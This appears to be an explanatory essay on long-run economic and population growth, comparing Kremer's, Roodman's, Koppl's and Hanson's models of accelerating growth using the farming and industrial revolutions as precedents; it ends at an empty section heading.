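# The Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions as precedents for accelerating growth

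## What has grown, and the shapes growth can take

The Neolithic Revolution, the change from hunting and gathering to farming, began about 12,000 years ago. The Industrial Revolution, the change from muscle, wind and water power to engines and factories, began in Britain in the eighteenth century. On the usual account, the world's population and output grew much faster after each revolution than before. Together they are the main historical evidence on whether world economic growth could speed up again, a question that artificial intelligence has made more relevant.

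Anatomically modern humans have existed for some 200,000 years. They lived mainly by hunting and gathering for more than 95% of that time (Larson, Piperno and colleagues, *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, 2014). In 10,000 BCE there were about 4 million of them, less than half of London's population today (Our World in Data, *How has world population growth changed over time?*, 2023). Kremer compiled population estimates from prehistory to 1990 in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In these estimates, the human population grew by about 0.003% a year between 25,000 and 10,000 BCE. At that rate, a group of 1,000 people gains one member every 32 years.

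As the last ice age ended, people in several places began to cultivate plants and keep animals. Larson and colleagues count at least eleven regions, across most continents, where farming began independently, in two main periods: 12,000 to 9,000 years ago and 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. The landscapes ranged from tropical forest to desert and high mountains, and Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling domestication*, doubt that any single cause can explain why farming began in all of these regions. The transition was also slower than the word "revolution" suggests. Domesticated cereals keep their ripe seeds instead of scattering them as wild ones do, and this trait took some 2,000 to 4,000 years to become fixed in wheat, barley and rice.

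The outline below uses Kremer's estimates, which for the early dates are reconstructions from thin evidence. The last row uses World Bank data from *Population, Total for World* in FRED, the US Federal Reserve's statistical database. Each doubling time is how long a population would take to double if it kept growing at the rate shown.

| Way of life and date | People | Growth per year | Doubling time |
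|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 10,000 BCE | 4 million | 0.003% (previous 15,000 years) | 22,000 years |
| Farming, year 1 | 170 million | 0.07% (previous 5,000 years) | 1,000 years |
| Early industry, 1800 | 900 million | 0.6% (following 50 years) | 120 years |
| Today, 2025 | 8.2 billion | 0.9% (previous year) | 76 years |

Four rows leave out the setbacks and the peak in population growth. In Kremer's series, world population did not grow between 1200 and 1300, the century of the Mongol invasions, and it was lower in 1400 than in 1300, after the Black Death. Population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since more than halved. The fastest doubling on record, from 2.5 to 5 billion, took 37 years, from 1950 to 1987. Output has kept growing faster than that. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF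 raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), and at that rate it would double in about 23 years.

### Why population stands in for technology

Nobody measured the world's output before modern times, and technology is hard to measure in any period. Scholars therefore use population to study growth before 1800. They justify this with the theory Thomas Malthus published in 1798, which assumes that people with higher incomes raise more surviving children and that, because land is limited, each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the one before.

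Suppose farmers in such an economy learn to irrigate. Harvests rise, and for a while everyone eats better. But better-fed families raise more children, who share the same land, so output per worker falls back to the level at which the population is stable. The population ends up larger but no richer. After a plague, the survivors have more land each and live better until the population recovers.

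Kremer's version makes the link exact. Let output be Y = A·p^α·T^(1−α), where p is population, T is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponent 1−α is land's share in production. With land fixed and set to 1, income per person is A·p^(α−1). If income always returns to the same low level, which one can call m, then

p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α)).

Kremer suggests one third as a generous estimate of land's share. The exponent is then 3, so doubling technology multiplies population by eight. Between 10,000 BCE and 1800 the population in Kremer's series rose 225-fold, which on these assumptions a sixfold improvement in technology is enough to explain. If land's share is smaller, the improvement needed is also smaller. Population before 1800 is thus a better guide to the direction of technical change than to its amount.

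There is some direct evidence that economies did behave like this. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) compared countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Because population can itself affect technology, they relied on differences in technology that began in prehistory. Regions with more wild species fit for domestication took up farming earlier, and this left them technically ahead thousands of years later. Technically advanced countries had much denser populations, but the effect of technology on income per person was about a tenth as large as its effect on population density, and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Income estimates for those centuries are rough, so a modest effect could have escaped notice, but the contrast between the two results is what Malthus's theory predicts.

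After about 1800, population no longer tracks technology. Ashraf and Galor note that income per person has risen roughly tenfold in two centuries. In a Malthusian economy, more births would have offset that gain, but in most of the world families had fewer children as they grew richer. Population growth has therefore slowed markedly over the last sixty years, and using it to measure technology would wrongly suggest that invention has been fading since the 1960s.

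Two other measures track growth from that point on. One is gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for prices. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) uses a series that runs, in 1990 dollars, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. The first figure is 4 million people times $400, a conventional allowance for bare subsistence, so at that end of the series GWP adds no information to the population estimate. The two measures diverge only in the industrial era. GWP has grown about a hundredfold since 1820, while population has grown about eightfold since 1800.

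Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour, capital and land do not explain. TFP doubles if a country harvests twice as much from the same workers, machines and fields, but stays the same if the country doubles all those inputs to get the same increase. The A in Kremer's formula is TFP. Economists use TFP as a measure of technology and organisation, but they calculate it as a remainder, so it includes any errors in measuring the inputs.

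### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whichever quantity one picks, the question is how its growth depends on the size it has already reached. A single equation covers the main possibilities. In the notation of Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, it is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B).

Here y is the quantity, dy/dt is the amount it gains per year, and s is a constant that sets the overall speed of growth. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. The scale exponent B determines how strongly the growth rate depends on size. When y doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^B.

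With B = −1, the right-hand side is s. The quantity gains the same amount every year, which is linear growth, and its growth rate falls as it gets larger. With B = 0, the growth rate is s at every size, so growth is exponential. With B = 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, which is hyperbolic growth. A quantity twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms and gains four times as much per year.

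To see how far these paths diverge, suppose each starts at a level of 1 and initially grows by 1% a year, so that s = 0.01.

| | Linear (B = −1) | Exponential (B = 0) | Hyperbolic (B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level after t years | 1 + 0.01t | e^(0.01t) | 1/(1 − 0.01t) |
| After 50 years | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2.0 |
| Growth rate in year 50 | 0.67% | 1% | 2% |
| After 90 years | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| Growth rate in year 90 | 0.53% | 1% | 10% |
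| After 100 years | 2.0 | 2.72 | infinite |

At year 50 the levels are within a third of one another, and someone with rough data could easily mistake one path for another. By year 90 the paths are unmistakably different. The hyperbolic quantity becomes infinite at year 100 because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. It takes 50 years to go from 1 to 2, then 25 years to reach 4, then 12.5 to reach 8, and the endless series 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … adds up to 100. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. No population or economy can become infinite, so the formula has to fail at some point before then.

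Every positive B leads to a singularity, but a weaker dependence on size delays it. With B = 0.5 and the same start, the level is 1.78 after 50 years and 3.3 after 90, and it reaches infinity in year 200. Growth with a rising percentage rate is called superexponential, and not all of it leads to a singularity. Roodman mentions a model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which growth can speed up forever without ever reaching infinity.

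When Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot applied the equation to world population in 1960, they pointed out that B reflects how people interact. When B is zero, growth is exponential and requires no interaction. For example, two separate populations that each grow at 1% a year also grow at 1% when counted together, whether or not they ever meet. When B is not zero, the growth rate depends on population size, which requires some interaction. A larger population grows more slowly if people mostly compete for the same scarce resources, but it can grow faster if they copy one another's inventions.

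"Linear" here always means growth in equal absolute steps, as in 100, 110, 120. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, linear growth flattens out, exponential growth is a straight line, and superexponential growth bends upward. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) observed this upward bend in human numbers from the year 0 to 1970. Growth can also be fast without being exponential. World population has not grown exponentially since the 1960s, because its growth rate has fallen. Its growth over the last half-century has been close to linear, as the fifth, sixth and seventh billion each took 12 or 13 years to arrive.

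### Where new ideas come from

The growth equation describes a shape and leaves the cause open. For the cause, economists use a second equation, for the production of ideas:

dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^φ.

The left side is the yearly improvement in technology. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much, and if λ is below 1, they find less than twice as much. The exponent φ describes how past ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries help, as better instruments do, and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made and the rest are harder to find.

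If research effort stays constant, technology grows exponentially when φ = 1 and linearly when φ = 0. In a Malthusian economy, however, research effort grows, because better technology feeds more people and so adds potential inventors, whose discoveries everyone can use at the same time. Kremer works out what follows when λ = 1 and inventors are a fixed share of the population. With φ = 1, the population growth rate is proportional to population, which is the hyperbolic case. With φ = 0, past ideas don't help produce new ones, but the growth rate is still proportional to population raised to the power of about two thirds. Growth could therefore have accelerated before 1800 even if existing knowledge did not make new discoveries easier, as long as it allowed the population to grow.

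Scholars read the record in three main ways, and they disagree partly because they look at different quantities. The first two accounts below deal with population and GWP, and the third with TFP. The first is that growth has accelerated continuously, with B above zero, because more people had more ideas and better technology supported more people. In this account, the two revolutions were surges in one long rise. The second, which the economist Robin Hanson has worked out, is that history consists of a few separate eras, or growth modes, in each of which the economy grew exponentially at its own rate until a much faster mode overtook it. The third is that productivity grows linearly, by about the same absolute amount each year, and that on rare occasions this yearly amount jumps.

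## The view that growth accelerated continuously, because more people had more ideas

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gave a date on which the human population would become infinite: Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted the growth equation to 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, and found a scale exponent of about 1. That is hyperbolic growth, in which population is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. Their curve comes to roughly

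population = 180 billion / (years left until November 2026).

For 1800 this gives 0.8 billion people, and for 1960 it gives 2.7 billion. Kremer's figures for those years are 0.9 and 3.0 billion.

The exact day was a joke. Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper put the margin of error at five and a half years either way. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks the whole forecast was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha (2026), *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, writes that von Foerster expected some social, biological or ecological limit to regulate population like a thermostat, as a "people-stat", and wanted people to limit their numbers before scarcity did.

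When the day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive. The table compares the rounded curve with the population series that Roodman compiled.

| Year | People, on the curve | People, actual | Growth per year, on the curve | Growth per year, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.2 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 4.9 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 6.9 billion | 6.1% | 1.2% |
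| 2019 | 24 billion | 7.6 billion | 13% | 1.1% |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation gave fairly accurate projections until about 1993. Actual growth had already dropped below the curve's by the mid-1970s, but this didn't show in the population level for almost another twenty years. A plain exponential forecast made in 1960, using the 1.8% growth rate of the 1950s, would have put the 1990 population at 5.2 billion, which is closer to the actual figure than the hyperbolic curve's projection. Thirty years of good forecasts are therefore not enough to distinguish hyperbolic from exponential growth, and the evidence for acceleration has to come from the much longer period before 1960.

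The curve failed because people chose to have fewer children, a possibility that, as Cohen notes, von Foerster had not allowed for. He could not have predicted this from his equation, which described how fast the population had grown but not why. Economists later offered an explanation for that growth.

### Kremer's model

Kremer derived the same equation from assumptions about how people live and invent. The central assumption is that technology is nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea does not leave less of it for others. Working out how to make a plough takes the same effort whether one village or a whole continent uses it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone in it can use them all. The economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon had already made this argument, and Kremer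 combined it with Malthus's theory of population in four steps.

1. With land fixed, income per person is A·p^(α−1), where A is technology, p is population and 1−α is land's share in production.
2. Income always returns to subsistence, so population must grow at 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of technology, or three times as fast if land's share is one third.
3. Technology grows at the rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Twice as many people improve it twice as fast in percentage terms.
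4. Putting step 3 into step 2 gives

growth rate of population = [g/(1−α)]·p.

The bracket is a constant, so the growth rate is proportional to the number of people. This is the hyperbolic case, B = 1.

The argument depends most on step 3, which faces some obvious objections. China and India had enormous populations in the twentieth century but, when Kremer was writing, had contributed few new technologies. Kremer answers that ideas cross borders, if slowly, so a country's growth depends on how many people it can learn from worldwide. Belgium is rich because it can use inventions from everywhere. He also concedes that poor people may invent less, in which case population growth that makes everyone poorer could slow invention. By his calculation, this happens only if a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. This objection also matters less over millennia,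 because in a Malthusian economy income stays near the same level as population grows.

Ester Boserup, an economist who studied farming, had argued instead that people adopt new methods when crowding forces them to. Kremer doubts that need could be the main cause of invention, because over most of history incomes rose slowly while technology improved faster and faster. If need drove invention, people should have invented less as they became better off.

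The simple model implies infinite population, just as the 1960 curve did. Kremer's fuller version avoids this by dropping the assumption that population adjusts instantly. Because people can only multiply so fast, births fall behind as technology accelerates, and income starts to rise. Kremer then assumes, in line with studies of fertility, that beyond a certain income people have fewer children as they get richer. Population growth therefore peaks and declines. The acceleration ends in prosperity, without famine or collapse, which is roughly what happened after the 1960s. Kremer wrote in 1993, when the decline was already visible, so his model explains it after the fact.

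#### The regressions

If technology improved at a steady rate regardless of population size, population would grow exponentially, at the same rate whether it was large or small. Kremer tested this on 37 intervals between 1 million BCE and 1990 by comparing the growth rate in each interval with the population at its start.

Kremer found that annual population growth was 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, with a standard error of 0.03. The fitted growth rate at zero population is close to zero, as the model requires. If land's share is one third, the slope means that each billion people improved technology by about 0.17% a year. The slope is almost the same, 0.54, using only the data after 200 BCE, and between 0.50 and 0.82 using three other sets of population estimates. When Kremer estimated the scale exponent from the data, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4,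 depending on how he weighted the intervals and whether he ended the sample in 1960.

Population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, but much of that comes from the twentieth century, when both were far higher than before. When Kremer gives longer intervals more weight, the share drops to 62%, though the slope barely changes. Without the weighting, the relationship also loses statistical significance for centuries at a time, from the decline of Rome until about 1000 and again after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death.

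Kremer relies on averages over very long periods, in which such disasters matter less. By his figures, population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. The early figures are open to dispute, but the growth estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of fifty to erase the first jump. The averages are good evidence that growth rose before industry, but much weaker evidence that it rose smoothly, in proportion to population, because a few separate eras with different growth rates would also produce three averages like these.

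### Regions that rising seas cut off

World population history is a single case in which many things rose together, so Kremer looked for populations that had developed separately. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded land bridges. This nearly ended contact between the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island between Tasmania and mainland Australia. If all five began with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre, the larger regions would have had more inventors. By 1500 they should have had better technology and denser populations.

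The last column below shows the densities that Kremer's equation gives for 1500 when he sets research productivity so that the equation matches the Old World's density.

| Region | Land (km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | People per km², in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
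| Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | none | 0 | not given |

Larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians did too, but they lacked the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, and had lost the skill of making bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if size and technology were unrelated, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance once in 24 times, and all five once in 120 times.

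Those odds are evidence against luck, but not against other causes that happen to go with size. The five places differed in many other ways. More than half of Australia is desert, while most of Tasmania has decent rainfall. The seas isolated the regions at different dates, Flinders Island perhaps only 8,700 years ago. The Sahara kept most of Africa nearly separate from Eurasia, so the Old World was not really one pool of inventors.

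Differences in wild plants and animals are probably the most serious problem. Ashraf and Galor found that regions with more species fit for domestication had a lasting technical lead, and a huge landmass is likely to contain more such species. Eurasia could have led the Americas because it had wheat, cattle and horses, even if the number of inventors made no difference. Five cases are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

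The sizes of the gaps are a stricter test than the order, and the results are mixed. The model correctly gives Australia and Tasmania similar densities despite a hundredfold difference in area, because hyperbolic growth stays almost flat for a very long time when a population starts small. But it puts the Americas at less than a sixth of their estimated density, even though Kremer's source for that estimate is at the low end of the range. Matching the Old World also requires research productivity more than six times as high as his regressions suggest. Kremer shows that a larger starting population, and treating Africa south of the Sahara as a separate region, would narrow both gaps.

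The comparison is most convincing for the smallest populations. Tasmania's few thousand people invented slowly and also lost skills they had once had, such as carving bone. It is hard to see how a shortage of wild grasses could have caused that loss. A more natural explanation is that the population was too small to maintain its skills.

### Roodman's model, with chance built in

Kremer tested this idea using population data. In 2020, Roodman applied it to gross world product, which he considers a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. He also changed the model so that chance events affect later growth. In Kremer's regressions, a plague affects growth only in the interval when it happens. But if a society's size drives its growth, a plague should also slow all later growth, because fewer survivors have fewer ideas, and a lucky early invention should make all later ones come sooner.

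To capture this, Roodman used the mathematics that financial economists use for share prices, in which random shocks arrive continuously and build on one another. His equation is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2)·dW.

Y is GWP. The term with s is the earlier growth equation, with scale exponent B. The term with δ allows for steady decay, as when skills are lost or buildings fall down. In the last term, dW is a random step, up or down, and σ sets the size of the steps. Roodman chose this form for the random term because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misstate how much luck affected economic history.

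He fitted the equation to 36 GWP figures from 10,000 BCE to 2019, using only one per decade after 1950 to keep business cycles from distorting the result. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of the newest. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that the growth rate rises by about 46% when GWP doubles. A statistical test decisively rejects exponential growth (B = 0).

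Roodman then ran the equation forward 10,000 times from the GWP of 10,000 BCE, with different random variation each time. He reports that in one of the first twenty runs growth takes off before 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE. Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. On this view, the farming and industrial revolutions look like small fluctuations in a long rise.

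When the paths start from 2019 instead, half of them reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. The probability that a path never reaches infinity is about 10^−69.

That last number applies to the world only if the equation is right. The date is fairly stable when the ancient data change. When Roodman raised and lowered all the early figures by large factors, the median stayed between 2043 and 2050. The date is more sensitive to the modern data. With yearly figures after 1950, B falls to 0.43 and the median moves to 2073. Applied to population alone, the same method gives a median of 2175.

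In a harder test, Roodman fitted the model to the figures up to 1700 and used it to predict GWP in 1820. Actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. He repeated this for 1870 and 1913, adding the newer figures each time, and actual GWP was above the 90th percentile both times. Since 1990, it has been low in the simulated range. If the model were right, high and low results would occur in random order. Three high results in a row suggest, as Roodman concludes, that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern. This is a problem for the view that growth accelerated continuously, because that view treats the Industrial Revolution as a continuation of that pattern.

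### How many years to infinity

The year 2047 also looks doubtful on simple arithmetic. Without random shocks and decay, GWP follows dy/dt = s·y^(1+B). Now consider the quantity x = y^(−B), which gets smaller as y gets larger and reaches zero when y becomes infinite. By the chain rule, dx/dt = −s·B, so x falls by the same amount every year. The time it takes to reach zero is its current value divided by that amount:

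years to infinity = y^(−B)/(s·B) = 1/(B × current growth rate),

because s·y^B is the growth rate.

With B = 1 and the 1.5% growth on von Foerster's curve in 1960, this gives 67 years, or about 2027, as expected. With Roodman's B of 0.55 and growth of 3% a year, it gives 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. Counting from 2019, that is around 2080, more than thirty years after his median date.

The difference comes from the growth rate. Roodman's fitted equation implies that the world economy was growing by about 7% a year in 2019, but his data show 2.9%. The curve passes close to actual GWP in 2019 but is far too steep there, much as the 1960 curve was still close to the actual population in 1990 even though its growth rate was badly off.

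Under the formula, the predicted date of infinity stays fixed only if the growth rate keeps rising. If growth stays at 3%, infinity is always 61 years away. World growth has not been rising since the 1960s, so recalculating the date every decade tends to make it later.

### Why Roodman reads infinity as instability

Roodman takes the infinity in 2047 as a sign that the equation leaves out something that becomes important when growth is very fast, not as a forecast. For example, the equation assumes that new techniques spread instantly, but they take time. People also change how much they save, study and spend on research when their circumstances change. And the economy depends on the earth's limited supply of energy and raw materials.

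He still keeps the underlying idea, because standard economic theory leads to it so easily. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each input gains 4 units in the next generation, going from 2 to 6. Inputs have tripled, so output grows by 3 × 3, or ninefold, to 36, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

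The growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956, which economics students still learn first, produces steady growth by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates whatever happens to output. Roodman knows of no equally simple theory that produces steady growth without assuming it. When he lets every input depend on output, the economy in his equations almost always either grows faster and faster or shrinks.

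This remains true if ideas get harder to find. In Roodman's example, output can settle at a constant level only if each doubling of technology cuts the discoveries made with a given research budget by a factor of more than 500. His reading of US data since 1930 suggests a factor of about 8.

Take-off can also turn into collapse. In one simulation, Roodman added natural resources that renew slowly and that production uses up. The economy accelerated as before, resources ran down faster and faster, and output fell to zero. He therefore concludes that the long-run record points to instability. He considers artificial intelligence the most plausible cause of another growth explosion, and includes environmental damage and an AI disaster among the possible causes of a collapse.

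The argument is strongest as a warning against assuming steady growth without explaining it. It is weaker as evidence that acceleration will resume, because richer societies, which once had more children, now have fewer. Output still funds machines, schools and laboratories, but it no longer leads to more people, who were the main source of new ideas in Kremer's model.

### New ideas as combinations of old ones

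Another explanation for continuous acceleration doesn't depend on the number of people. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that inventors mostly tinker with what already exists. They improve an axe, or put an engine on a glider to make an aeroplane. The more kinds of goods there are, the more combinations people can try.

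Let M be the number of different kinds of goods. In each period, every single good, pair, triple and set of four has a small fixed chance of leading to a useful new good:

new goods = P·[α₁·M + α₂·(pairs) + α₃·(triples) + α₄·(sets of four)].

P sets the overall chance of success, and the α's are smaller for larger combinations, which are less likely to work. But as goods accumulate, the number of possible combinations soon grows enough to outweigh the lower chance of success. Fifty goods form 1,225 pairs and about 230,000 sets of four. Doubling the goods to a hundred gives 4,950 pairs and about 3.9 million sets of four, which is 17 times as many sets of four.

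The result is a very long period in which little seems to happen, followed by a sudden take-off, even though the process itself does not change at that point. As long as P is above zero, take-off is certain to come eventually.

Koppl and colleagues use this to argue against special explanations of the Industrial Revolution, such as Calvinism, England's political settlement of 1688 or a new respect for merchants. In their view the place and time, England around 1800, were "largely accidental". They say bad institutions only lower P, which delays the take-off but can't prevent it. Their example is a Roman story in which an inventor shows the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass, and the emperor has him killed for fear that the new material will make gold worthless.

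The model shows that a sudden take-off doesn't need a sudden cause, but it doesn't establish the claim about England, because its equations describe one world with a single value of P rather than separate countries. They can't be used to test whether England's institutions raised its chances, and a higher P in one country could easily decide where the take-off begins. Koppl and colleagues also didn't measure the number of kinds of goods. They chose the starting number and the chances of success so that the resulting output roughly matches world output since the year 1.

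Once there are many goods, sets of four dominate, and the yearly gain in technology is proportional to M^4. In the equation for ideas, dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^φ, this means φ = 4 and λ = 0, so new ideas depend only on existing ideas, not on the number of researchers. Kremer had already considered this case, because before 1800 it would produce the same hyperbolic population growth as his own model. He also gave a reason to doubt any model of this type. With φ = 4, each doubling of technology makes its growth rate eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled between the Second World War and 1990, but its growth rate did not come close to rising eightfold. Koppl and colleagues, however, accept that technology may be heading for a change of regime, as population growth was in the 1960s.

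Tasmania is a problem for the combinatorial model too. If all regions began with similar tools and only combinations mattered, a small island should have kept pace with a continent. The two accounts fit together better if there are plenty of possible combinations but people have to try them out. Population would then set the pace, because hundreds of millions of Eurasians could test many more combinations than a few thousand Tasmanians could.

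## The view that growth came in a few separate eras

Roodman's equation underestimated how fast the world economy grew in the nineteenth century. Robin Hanson's model of separate growth modes allows for breaks of that kind. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, counts three modes in human history: hunting, farming and industry. According to Roodman, Hanson was the first to study economic output, rather than population, over such a long period.

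The early farming era is a good reason to take the idea seriously. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, uses Kremer's population series, in which the world had 7 million people in 4000 BCE and 14 million in 3000 BCE. That is growth of 0.07% a year, almost twenty times the 0.004% that Kremer's regression gives for a population of 7 million. Growth also didn't speed up steadily as population rose. Between the years 1 and 1000, when there were at least 170 million people, the population grew by about 0.04% a year, slower than in the fourth millennium BCE. These figures are rough, but a constant rate with large swings around it describes them better than a rate proportional to population.

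### Adding up exponentials

Hanson took most of his data from the economist Brad De Long, who combined Kremer's population estimates with largely Malthusian estimates of income per person. De Long explains this in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014). For the period before 10,000 BCE, Hanson used two newer population estimates: about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE, based on genetic evidence, and half a million around 750,000 BCE. This gave him 54 estimates of GWP.

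He then described GWP as a sum of terms, each with its own fixed doubling time:

GWP = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + c₃·2^(t/D₃) + …

Here t is time in years, each D is a doubling time, and each c sets a term's starting size. The growth rate of the total is the average of the terms' growth rates, weighted by each term's share of the total.

Suppose a new sector makes up 0.1% of an economy that otherwise barely grows, and the sector grows by 4.7% a year, doubling every 15 years. At first it adds 0.005 percentage points to total growth. After 75 years it makes up about 3% of the economy and adds 0.15 points, which is still hard to notice. After another 75 years it is about half the economy, and the total is growing by more than 2% a year. Anyone looking only at the total would see centuries of near-stagnation and then a take-off, even though the new sector grew at the same rate throughout.

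Hanson needed four exponential terms for a good fit. Their doubling times are 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years and 15 years. The second, third and fourth terms became the largest in 4700 BCE, 1730 and 1903 respectively. The average error is 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004.

Two of these terms clearly represent hunting and farming, and the 15-year term represents modern industry. The 58-year term is harder to interpret. Hanson thinks it appears only because the change from farming to industry was more gradual than a simple sum allows.

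Roodman also points out that every mode in a sum of exponentials exists from the beginning, so the formula implies that farming and industry were already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, at levels too small to measure. In Hanson's fit, farming supported the equivalent of about 4 million people in 4700 BCE. Going back in time, halving that every 860 years takes it below one person by about 24,000 BCE, long before anyone farmed. This doesn't harm the fit, but it means the formula can't explain how a new mode begins. Hanson suggests that a mode needs a minimum scale. Farming may have been impossible until hunters lived densely enough, and industry until there were enough farmers.

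### Sharp and gradual transitions

To do without the 58-year term, Hanson replaced the sum with a formula that economists use to describe how easily one input can replace another. They call it a constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, function. For an old mode x and a new mode y, it is

GWP = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

With a = 1, this is the simple sum. When a is larger, the economy switches to the faster mode more abruptly, and when a is close to zero, the switch takes a very long time. The growth rate of GWP is still a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, but the weight on the new mode is now y^a/(x^a + y^a). For that weight to rise from 10% to 90%, (y/x)^a has to grow 81-fold, which takes 6.34/a doublings of the new mode relative to the old one.

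With this formula, three modes are enough, and the average error is 1.7%. For comparison, Hanson adds an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains, because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until brains reached human size.

| Mode | Doubling time | Dominant from | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | unknown | 16 (brain size) |
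| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times | more than 9.2 |

The best value of a is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. With these values, farming's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, less than three of its doubling times. Industry's weight takes about 430 years, or 67 doubling times, to make the same rise, from about 1806 to 2234. Hanson's explanation is that farming replaced hunting because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories supplied farms with better tools.

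Farming was also the more abrupt change by a simpler measure. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looks for times when gross world product doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. This happened between 4000 and 3000 BCE, and probably between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, but not during the Industrial Revolution, because growth had already sped up over the centuries before factories spread.

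The CES version is harder to interpret than the sum. With a = 0.094, two equal terms combine into an output about 1,600 times as large as either one, so x and y can't be two sectors whose products add up to GWP. The date of 2020 is also awkward because, as Hanson acknowledges, if the new mode overtakes the old one only then, much of today's economy outside farming must belong to the "old" mode. He tentatively suggests that the new mode is closer to science, in which networks of specialists develop and spread knowledge, than to factories.

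### How Hanson gets a doubling time of weeks

In his forecast, Hanson assumes that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones. The industrial doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. If the next mode is faster by one of the three factors in the table, its doubling time would be 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubles every 2.3 weeks would grow about seven-million-fold in a year.

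The date of the next transition is less certain. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings of GWP, a new mode should have replaced industry in 1976, based on farming, or in 1996, based on hunting. Both dates had passed when Hanson wrote. The date based on the 16 doublings of brain size is 2072. Hanson also counted the doublings of each mode's own term instead of GWP, which gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

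These figures come from the May 2000 version. Hanson revised the paper again that October and changed the forecast slightly. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less" from the October version. In May Hanson wrote that the world "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, and in October that it "could see" one. In the later abstract, he gives the doubling time in days rather than weeks and writes that the evidence "weakly suggests" a new mode.

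### World growth since 2000

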